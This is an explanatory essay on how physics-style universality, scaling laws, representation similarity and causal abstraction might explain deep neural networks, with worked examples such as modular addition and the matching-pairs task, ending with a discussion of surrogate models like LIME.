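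The rank of a mode is one candidate for the scale. Another is the noise level in diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove random noise. Adding noise to a photograph destroys the texture of a coat before the outline of the person, so the noise level orders details from fine to coarse. In a language model, the scale might be a length of text, since the topic can stay the same for pages while the grammar changes from word to word. It is equally unclear which parts of a network count as neighbours. They might be adjacent pixels, adjacent words or similar patterns of activity.

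Researchers' tools add scales of their own. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity into features that people can often recognize. Greenspan and colleagues describe how a larger autoencoder may split a "scientist" feature into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The split might follow a division the network has learned or result from the autoencoder's size.

None of this rules out universality. Physicists also have several ways to renormalize a magnet, and they can check that the results agree. Greenspan and colleagues think some choices of scale for networks may also lead to similar descriptions. Until someone shows that they do, a universality class found with one choice of scale may not hold under another.

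### Does the data set the exponent?

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive the exponent for language models without using the RG. In ordinary text, the correlation between words n places apart falls roughly as n^(−δ). A sample of P words measures any correlation with an error of about 1/√P, so a network can learn to use a word n places back only if n^(−δ) is larger than that. Its reach therefore grows as P^(1/(2δ)). If δ were 1, a hundred times as much text would let it look back ten times as far. Looking further back makes the next word easier to predict, and the remaining uncertainty falls as n^(−γ). Together these give

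loss above the floor ∝ P^(−γ/(2δ))

Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks of two common designs, GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style, on short children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. The losses fell at close to the predicted rates, and the prediction had no adjustable parameters. The value of γ was 0.325 for the stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia, and on the stories it hardly changed between designs. One weakness is that nobody can count enough text to measure γ directly, so they estimated it from the performance of trained networks.

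The derivation assumes that a network quickly learns to use all the context within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and for kernel methods, which use a fixed kernel. That expectation conflicts with using the RG theory to explain language models, because the theory's networks behave more and more like kernel methods as their data grows.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the data hardly affects the exponents. In their view, the loss is the sum of a fixed minimum and three terms, which are inversely proportional to the network's width, its depth and the cube root of the amount of data, respectively. They attribute the cube root to softmax, the function that turns a language model's scores into probabilities. They argue that the details of the data and the design change only the terms' coefficients.

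| | What sets the data exponent | What drops out | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peraza Coppola and colleagues | How fast the kernel's modes and the target's modes weaken | Finite width, some changes to the loss formula | Simulations |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | Correlation and predictability in the text | Differences between deep designs | Small language models trained for the purpose |
| Liu and Gore | Softmax | Most details of data and design | Published results for several model families |

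Liu and Gore cite the Chinchilla family of language models, for which the original researchers reported a data exponent of 0.28 and a later replication found 0.37. Although both are near one third, a thousandfold increase in data would cut the data-dependent part of the loss sevenfold with the first exponent and thirteenfold with the second. These measurements are too rough to distinguish a universal exponent of one third from one that varies moderately with the text. Training the same network on texts with different statistics would be a better test, although the two theories may partly describe different situations. Cagnetta and colleagues study networks limited only by the amount of data, while Liu and Gore think the number of training steps matters more.

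It is also unclear whether scaling exponents depend on the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the weights. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) compares seven optimizers on a toy network with a single softmax layer. The loss has two parts, whose exponents differ considerably between optimizers. But for all seven, twice one exponent plus the other equals 1 within a few percent, so the best achievable loss follows the same one-third power law. However, Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found that the exponent does depend on the optimizer in another toy system, random-feature regression, where only the last layer is trained. They leave open whether the effect carries over to large language models.

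Symmetry may provide a firmer starting point. If we swap two units in a layer, along with all their connections, the network computes the same function. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) uses this fact to derive one form for the training of any smooth network whose layers have interchangeable parts. The network's design affects only a table of coefficients in that form. The method follows Landau's treatment of magnets, which uses the simplest formula that the symmetry allows. But Landau's method led to the mean-field exponent, so a formula derived from symmetry can still give the wrong number.

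### Loss curves that fall on top of each other

In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared how the loss falls over the whole of training in networks of different sizes. They trained networks with about 10 to 80 million weights to predict either images piece by piece or the next move in a chess game. They then plotted each network's loss above the floor, as a fraction of its final value, against the fraction of training completed. The curves for all sizes coincided. When the researchers shrank the weight adjustments towards zero during training, the rescaled curves of different-sized networks differed less, for much of the run, than the unscaled losses of same-sized networks with different random starts.

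Some algebra explains most of this. Suppose that the loss above the floor is t^(−μ) + p^(−ν), where t is the training time and p the number of weights, in suitable units. If engineers train each network for the time that makes the best use of their computing power, the two terms end up in the same proportion in networks of every size. For example, suppose they end up equal and μ is 1/3. An eighth of the way through training, the first term is twice its final value, so the loss above the floor is 1.5 times its final value, whatever the network's size. Qiu and colleagues assume the power laws rather than derive them.

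Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found the same collapse in language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion weights. The curves collapsed only when models of every size had the same amount of training text per weight, the same schedule for the size of the adjustments, and a matching timescale over which the optimizer averages its updates. Meta's Llama-2 models did not meet these conditions, and their curves do not collapse. The pattern is regular enough that, in one run, a departure from the shared curve revealed a numerical fault well before the ordinary loss curve did. *Abra* (2026) also reports a collapse for image-generating diffusion models, but only three model sizes allowed a proper test.

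Each collapse compares networks of one design at different sizes, whereas Guggenheim's similar-looking plot compared eight different fluids. Changing the training schedule also produces a different shared curve. The collapse is therefore good evidence that size stops mattering once engineers have tuned the training, but much weaker evidence that design stops mattering.

### Do networks represent the world alike?

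Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, called the layer's representation of that input. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that different networks have similar representations. Researchers have found similarities between networks with different random starting weights, widths and designs, between networks trained on photographs of objects and networks trained on photographs of places, and even between vision models and language models. The similarity tends to grow as models become larger and more capable. Some researchers infer that networks are converging on a single "Platonic" representation of reality.

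How similar two networks look depends on the measure. A popular one, centered kernel alignment (CKA), scores how similarly the networks arrange the same inputs, from 0 to 1. It ignores rotations and changes of scale, so it doesn't matter which unit does what. Another measure takes an input's ten nearest neighbours in each network and divides the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one. If the lists share five, the score is 5/15, or about 0.33. CKA depends mostly on the overall arrangement, while the neighbour measure depends on local detail.

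Network size alone can raise a CKA score. If two networks with D units per layer produced unrelated random noise for N inputs, the standard formula would give them a score of about D/(N + D). For 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 with 100 units and 0.5 with 1,000. Real representations are not random noise, and researchers can correct for chance or use more inputs, but a score that rises with network size doesn't by itself show convergence. Simon and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, which found that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the measure. They add that nobody fully knows how far the convergence extends or in which settings it occurs.

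Differently built networks may become alike because their data is alike. Photographs, sounds and texts share statistical regularities, including power laws and structure at many scales. Training may also favour particular solutions. In deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, a common training method provably leads to matching representations. Wide layers of random, untrained features become alike by the law of large numbers, because they average over so many features that the particular ones stop mattering. These two results are derivations of the kind physicists want, but only for simplified networks. In ordinary trained networks the similarity has been measured but not derived, and networks trained on overlapping data are no more independent as evidence than lineages that inherited the same gene.

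In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich tested a more specific claim, which Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022. The claim is that robust networks trained for the same task end up with highly similar representations, whatever their design or random initial weights. Tiny changes to a photograph, often too small for people to notice, can make a network misclassify it, and engineers can make a network robust to such changes by including altered images in its training.

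On ImageNet1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Klabunde and colleagues confirmed this with four measures of similarity. The result did not hold on a 100-category subset or on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, where only the neighbour measure rose significantly with robustness. Even on ImageNet1k, the more robust networks agreed less often about what a photograph showed. Robust networks are usually less accurate, but these agreed far less often than their accuracies would have allowed. Most of the disagreement came from the last layer, which turns the representation into an answer, and retraining only that layer brought the answers closer together.

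Two networks can thus arrange photographs in much the same way and still draw the line between wolf and husky in different places. A researcher might be able to treat robust ImageNet1k networks as one class when explaining how they arrange photographs, but it would be a mistake to do so when explaining their answers.

### Adding on a clock face

Six hours after ten o'clock it is four o'clock. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. Researchers have trained many small networks to do it with a prime number in place of 12, because the task is simple enough for them to work out what the network does. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a network that added modulo 113. It placed the numbers around a circle, like hours on a clock, and added their angles using the identity

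cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It used five circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order.

*The Clock and the Pizza*, by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, described another method later that year. A network can take the midpoint between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 is in the direction of 2, as is the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 7 and 9 is in the direction of 8, which is opposite 2. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8. Every other sum has its own line, and the lines cut up the face like a pizza. The method fails for 5 and 11, which also add up to 4, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, where all the lines cross. With a prime number of positions, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are, and one pizza gives little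 information about them.

The network's design seemed to determine which method it learned. The clock method multiplies quantities that depend on the two inputs, which a standard transformer can do with its attention mechanism. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it could only average the inputs, they found the pizza method instead.

Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and of 3 when divided by 5. A prime has no smaller factors to divide by, so the networks use an approximate version of this method. Each circle narrows down the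 answer, and only the correct sum fits all the circles well.

All networks that add correctly are the same at a sufficiently abstract level, because they give the same answers. The proposal of McCracken and colleagues is more informative because it predicts how many circles a network needs. If each circle rules out about two-thirds of the remaining wrong answers, five circles are enough for 113 numbers, since 3⁵ is 243, and the number of circles needed grows only as the logarithm of the prime. They derived logarithmic growth for networks with several layers and confirmed it in experiments.

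Networks with different random starts often use different circles, but we can prove that the choice of circle doesn't matter. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant, modulo the prime, leaves all the sums correct. For example, if a + b = c, then 5a + 5b = 5c. Relabelling the numbers this way can turn any circle into any other, so no circle is better suited to addition than the rest. This argument relies on an exact symmetry of the task, much as arguments about magnets rely on the symmetry between up and down, and no such symmetry is known for recognizing faces.

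The difference between the clock and the pizza is not irrelevant in this way, because it affects how the networks behave. A network that uses the pizza method is less confident about numbers that are nearly opposite each other on its circles, while one that uses the clock method is not. The abstract algorithm may be enough to explain why both networks add correctly, but to explain why one of them is less confident about particular pairs of numbers, we need to know which method it uses.

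## When does a simple algorithm explain what a neural network does?

Two networks can produce the same sums but compute them in different ways, as the clock and pizza methods show. Saying that a network uses one of these methods is therefore a claim about its internal computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets out what would make such a claim true. Roughly, a network carries out an algorithm if changing the network's internal state has the same effect as making the matching change to the algorithm.

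### Do the pairs match?

One example is a task with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The task is to decide whether "the first two inputs match" and "the last two inputs match" are both true or both false. The answer is yes for (1, 0, 1, 0), where neither pair matches, and no for (1, 0, 1, 1), where only the last pair matches. Psychologists have used a version with shapes and faces to study abstract thought. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, but pigeons have not.

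The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues treat it as a causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. For instance, we can set "the last pair matches" to yes regardless of the inputs, and the final comparison will use that value.

The network is also a causal model, with more variables. The four units in its first hidden layer compute x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃, and replace any negative result with 0. If the first two inputs match, the first two units are both 0. Otherwise one of them is 1. The other two units work the same way for the last two inputs.

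Call the sum of the first two units a and the sum of the last two b. The second hidden layer computes a − b, b − a, a and b, again replacing negative results with 0. The output unit gives these the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so

output = |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)

or 0 if this is negative. An output of 0 means "agree" and a positive output means "disagree".

| Inputs | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Answer |
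|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −1.98, replaced by 0 | Agree |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | Disagree |
| (1, 0, 1, 0), with the last two values in the first hidden layer taken from (1, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | Disagree |

To compare the network with the algorithm, we need a map that translates the network's states into the algorithm's. Here two equal values in the first hidden layer translate as "this pair matches" and two unequal values as "it doesn't". The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention the map covers,

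translation of the network's state after the intervention = the algorithm's state after the matching intervention

The last row of the table shows a test of this. While the network processes (1, 0, 1, 0), we replace the hidden values for the last pair, which are (1, 0), with the values (0, 0) from another input. In the algorithm, the corresponding intervention changes "the last pair matches" from no to yes and leaves the first pair alone. The algorithm's answer changes to "disagree", and so does the network's.

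Swapping in (0, 1) instead would have changed nothing, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) both translate as "no match". The difference between them is conditionally irrelevant in Woodward's sense.

The map doesn't have to cover every state. For example, no input gives the last pair hidden values of (1, 1), because x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃ can't both be positive. If an experimenter forced those values, the map would translate them as a match because they are equal, and the algorithm would answer "disagree". But the network would output 0, or "agree". Geiger and colleagues leave such states out, so they compare the network with the algorithm only on hidden values that some input can produce.

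Here, interventions can distinguish between programs that give the same answers. With zeros and ones, the right answer is "agree" exactly when the number of ones is even. A program that compared the first input with the third, and the second with the fourth, would therefore match the network's answers on all 16 input combinations. But (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both produce four zeros in the network's first hidden layer, even though the first and third inputs match only in (0, 0, 0, 0). The layer has therefore lost information that this program would need.

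### Choosing the map

Geiger and colleagues designed this network by hand, so that each pair has its own units. Training rarely produces such a clean separation. When Geiger and other researchers trained a network on a version of the task, they couldn't find separate groups of units for the two pairs. They succeeded after rotating the space of hidden values, which means describing the same values along different axes. For example, if one unit holds s + t and another holds s − t, neither unit holds s, but half their sum equals s.

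Researchers train the rotation until swapping hidden values changes the network's answers as the algorithm predicts, then score the algorithm by how often its predictions hold for swaps not used in training. But a score of 90% might mean that the algorithm fits 90% of the inputs perfectly and the rest not at all, or that it fits all of them imperfectly. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore proposes sorting the inputs by whether their hidden values can replace one another, to find where an algorithm holds and where it fails.

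It isn't obvious which maps to allow. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that works out whether the first pair matches, then computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step, without checking the last pair separately. The last pair matches exactly when the circuit's two stored values are the same, and a map that uses this fact makes the original algorithm an abstraction of the circuit. But to change only "the first pair matches", an experimenter would have to fix one stored value and rewire how the circuit computes the other. Many people would say that this circuit solves the task differently from the algorithm.

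The definition also doesn't require the algorithm to be simple. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as we like, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for its task. They assume that:

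- the possible inputs can be listed one after another, as sentences can;
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input;
- in every layer, some hidden values lead to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The map can then work like a lookup table. It decodes the input from the hidden values, computes the algorithm's answer after the swap, and picks new hidden values that make the network give that answer. The map then does the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network.

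The hand-built network is an exception because its first hidden layer doesn't keep enough information to identify the input. We therefore couldn't find the program that compares the first input with the third in that layer, however complicated a map we used. But Sutter and colleagues show that transformers, the usual design for language models, almost certainly do keep enough information before training, if we ignore rounding errors.

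They also tested how easy such maps are to find. On a version of the matching-pairs task, they reached a score of over 80% with small networks whose weights were still random. They then gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the one that the second sentence hasn't mentioned. With complicated maps, it matched untrained models of every size perfectly. The algorithm can't explain what these models do, because they could not do the task at all.

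Simpler maps were more informative. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million weights, linear maps (here, rotations) came close to a perfect match only after full training, by which time the model could do the task. This suggests allowing only linear maps, as most researchers already do. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify this restriction in general, and some small networks store information in ways that no linear map captures.

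Putnam, who had used the peg example to defend higher-level explanation, raised a similar objection in 1988. He argued that, on a naive definition, it is trivially true that a physical system carries out a computation. Philosophers responded by also requiring the system to have the right causal structure. The new theorem shows that even this requirement is too weak if nothing limits the map.

### New inputs and further training

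Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition. They argue that even a contorted map gives an experimenter some control over the network, because it specifies which internal change will produce which answer. But they don't think every algorithm a network carries out explains its behaviour. A good explanation should also predict how the network will behave on untried inputs and after further training.

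They compare this with a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If she has learned the general algorithm, she should also succeed when the second pair is arrows pointing up or down. If she fails, we would conclude that she learned something narrower.

The hand-built network can fail such a test. Neither pair matches in (1, 0, 0.5, 0) or (1, 0, 0.001, 0), so the correct answer to both is "agree". The network gets the first right, since 0.5 − 0.99 × 1.5 is negative. For the second, its output is 0.999 − 0.99 × 1.001, or about 0.008, so it answers "disagree". When neither pair matches, the network goes wrong if one pair differs by more than 199 times as much as the other. The algorithm is therefore a perfect abstraction of the network for zeros and ones, but it gives different answers from the network for some other numbers.

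Some of the contorted maps also failed on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the match largely disappeared. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite research by Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict whether a language model would correctly answer a changed version of a task. In one task, the model had to judge whether a price lay between two numbers, and the changed version gave the price in another currency.

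This reply seems right, but it relies much less on the formal definition. Matching under intervention becomes one piece of evidence among several, and researchers must show separately that the match extends beyond the cases used to find it. Predicting the effects of further training is harder still, because training changes the weights. It may require an account of how the network learns as well as how it works now.

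The problem remains even if researchers use only linear maps. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a map that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether a language model gave a higher probability to "is" or "are". English has no such rule, and the model doesn't follow one. The map had joined two unrelated directions in the space of hidden values. One separated sentences about men from sentences about women, and the other pushed the model towards a singular or plural verb.

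Their other example is harder to dismiss because researchers had thought the explanation plausible. Llama 3.1, a language model, adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, and it might do so by carrying a one from the units to the tens, as people do when they add 27 and 64 on paper. To test this, the researchers replaced the carry value in 27 + 64 with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11, which should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. A linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, used to locate the carry value, passed tests of this kind. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions that the map had found, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before. If it had relied on those dimensions to carry, it should have done much worse.

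Networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so the deletion is good but not conclusive evidence against this form of the carrying algorithm. Sutter and colleagues conclude that an algorithm must match the network under intervention to explain it faithfully, but that such a match isn't enough.

### Explaining one network or a whole class

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for more than matching outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain networks by the mechanisms inside them. They require an explanation in this field to meet four conditions:

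- It is about the network itself, not the larger software system that contains it.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions.
- It follows the causes step by step from input to output, without gaps.
- Evidence could show it to be false.

Under one definition, an explanation is faithful to the extent that the hidden values it predicts at each layer match the network's. An explanation of addition that always gave the right sum but described steps the network doesn't take would not be faithful.

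A minimal-model explanation in Batterman and Rice's sense would instead show why many networks behave alike, and it could do so while misdescribing every one of them. For example, physicists derived a scaling law using an infinitely wide network. No real network is infinitely wide, so an explanation built on one fails to meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's second condition. But it may explain why the errors of many networks shrink in the same way as they get more data, which a list of the steps inside one network would not explain.

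Both ideals allow an explanation to leave out detail. They differ mainly over whether it can also say something false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that compress, and they think the right amount of detail depends on the purpose. Guaranteeing that a system is safe takes more precision than monitoring or steering it. An exact causal abstraction also leaves out a lot, but it says nothing false. For instance, the algorithm for the matching pairs omits which input in an unmatched pair is larger.

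It is less clear whether an algorithm explains a network when it describes the network only approximately. Suppose a trained network follows the matching-pairs algorithm on every input but one, where it treats two different items as a match. We could describe the network with a more complicated algorithm that includes the exception, or with the simple one, which is slightly inaccurate. Geiger and colleagues think the simple one may explain more, because it lets us say that the network has made a mistake. The simple algorithm idealizes a single network, which seems harmless as long as we know where the exception is.

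Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each network has one ideal explanation, which researchers try to recover. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to know, without treating any one of these as the true level. Williams and colleagues think different divisions of a network may likewise suit different purposes, such as controlling its outputs or detecting deception. This is plausible, but it doesn't make every division acceptable. If the model doesn't use the variable that the map found, the carrying algorithm would mislead us whatever our purpose.

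### Simplified stand-ins

Many people who want to explain a network's decisions never look inside it, and instead use a simpler model that imitates its answers. A popular method called LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, for example by covering parts of a photograph, and records how the network classifies each one. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most importance to the copies closest to the original. The largest weights indicate which parts of the photograph mattered most.

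Critics object that a stand-in only rationalizes the decision, because it calculates the answer differently from the network and sometimes gets a different answer. The philosopher Will Fleisher replies that the same is true of idealized models in science. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never interacted, yet it helps people understand gases. Similarly, a stand-in that ignores most of a photograph shows that the ignored parts made little difference to the decision. In one case, LIME revealed that a network was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

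Fleisher's argument shows that stand-ins can explain something, but not that a particular stand-in does. He acknowledges that different methods often identify different features as important to the same decision. A stand-in can also correctly predict the effects of small changes but not larger ones. In the matching-pairs task, changing any one input reverses the answer, so a weighted sum fitted close to (1, 0, 1, 0) would correctly give all four inputs the same importance. But it would also imply that changing two inputs reverses the answer even more firmly, when doing so actually restores the original answer. It also wouldn't indicate that the network compares inputs in pairs.

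LIME explains one decision at a time, whereas Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* defends stand-ins that summarize a whole model, such as a short decision tree. His main example is a tree that imitates a much more complicated model for predicting diabetes. The tree was less accurate than the original, but people could use it to identify high-risk groups and to work out how the prediction would differ for a patient with different details. Páez holds that understanding a model consists in being able to use it and reason about it in this way.

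Páez doesn't think such stand-ins are minimal models that pick out the true difference-makers. Usually many trees imitate the original about equally well, and a feature that one tree leaves out may appear in another. This is a problem for Fleisher's comparison with the gas law. Páez instead defends stand-ins as useful, but accepts that they are inadequate for developers who need to change the original model's algorithm.

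Decision trees that imitate a neural network also differ from minimal models in what they represent. A tree imitates one trained network, while the lattice gas, a minimal model, is supposed to represent a whole class of fluids. The tree shows how the network's prediction depends on a patient's details, but the disease may depend on them differently. If the tree suggests that lower cholesterol would change the prediction, it remains uncertain whether lower cholesterol would change the patient's risk (link uncertainty).

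Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its diabetes model ignores patients' postcodes. A theory of the whole class of models might predict how the model's errors would shrink with more data, but it wouldn't help here unless every model in the class treated postcodes alike. A decision tree that imitates the model without using postcodes is weak evidence, because an equally accurate tree might use them. Changing only the postcode in many real records and rerunning the model would give much better evidence about records like those.

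A faithful account of the model's mechanism could support the claim for untested records. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, that account would cover only the model, while the people affected deal with the whole system around it. If other software adjusts the model's scores by neighbourhood before a doctor sees them, postcodes affect the result even though the model ignores them.
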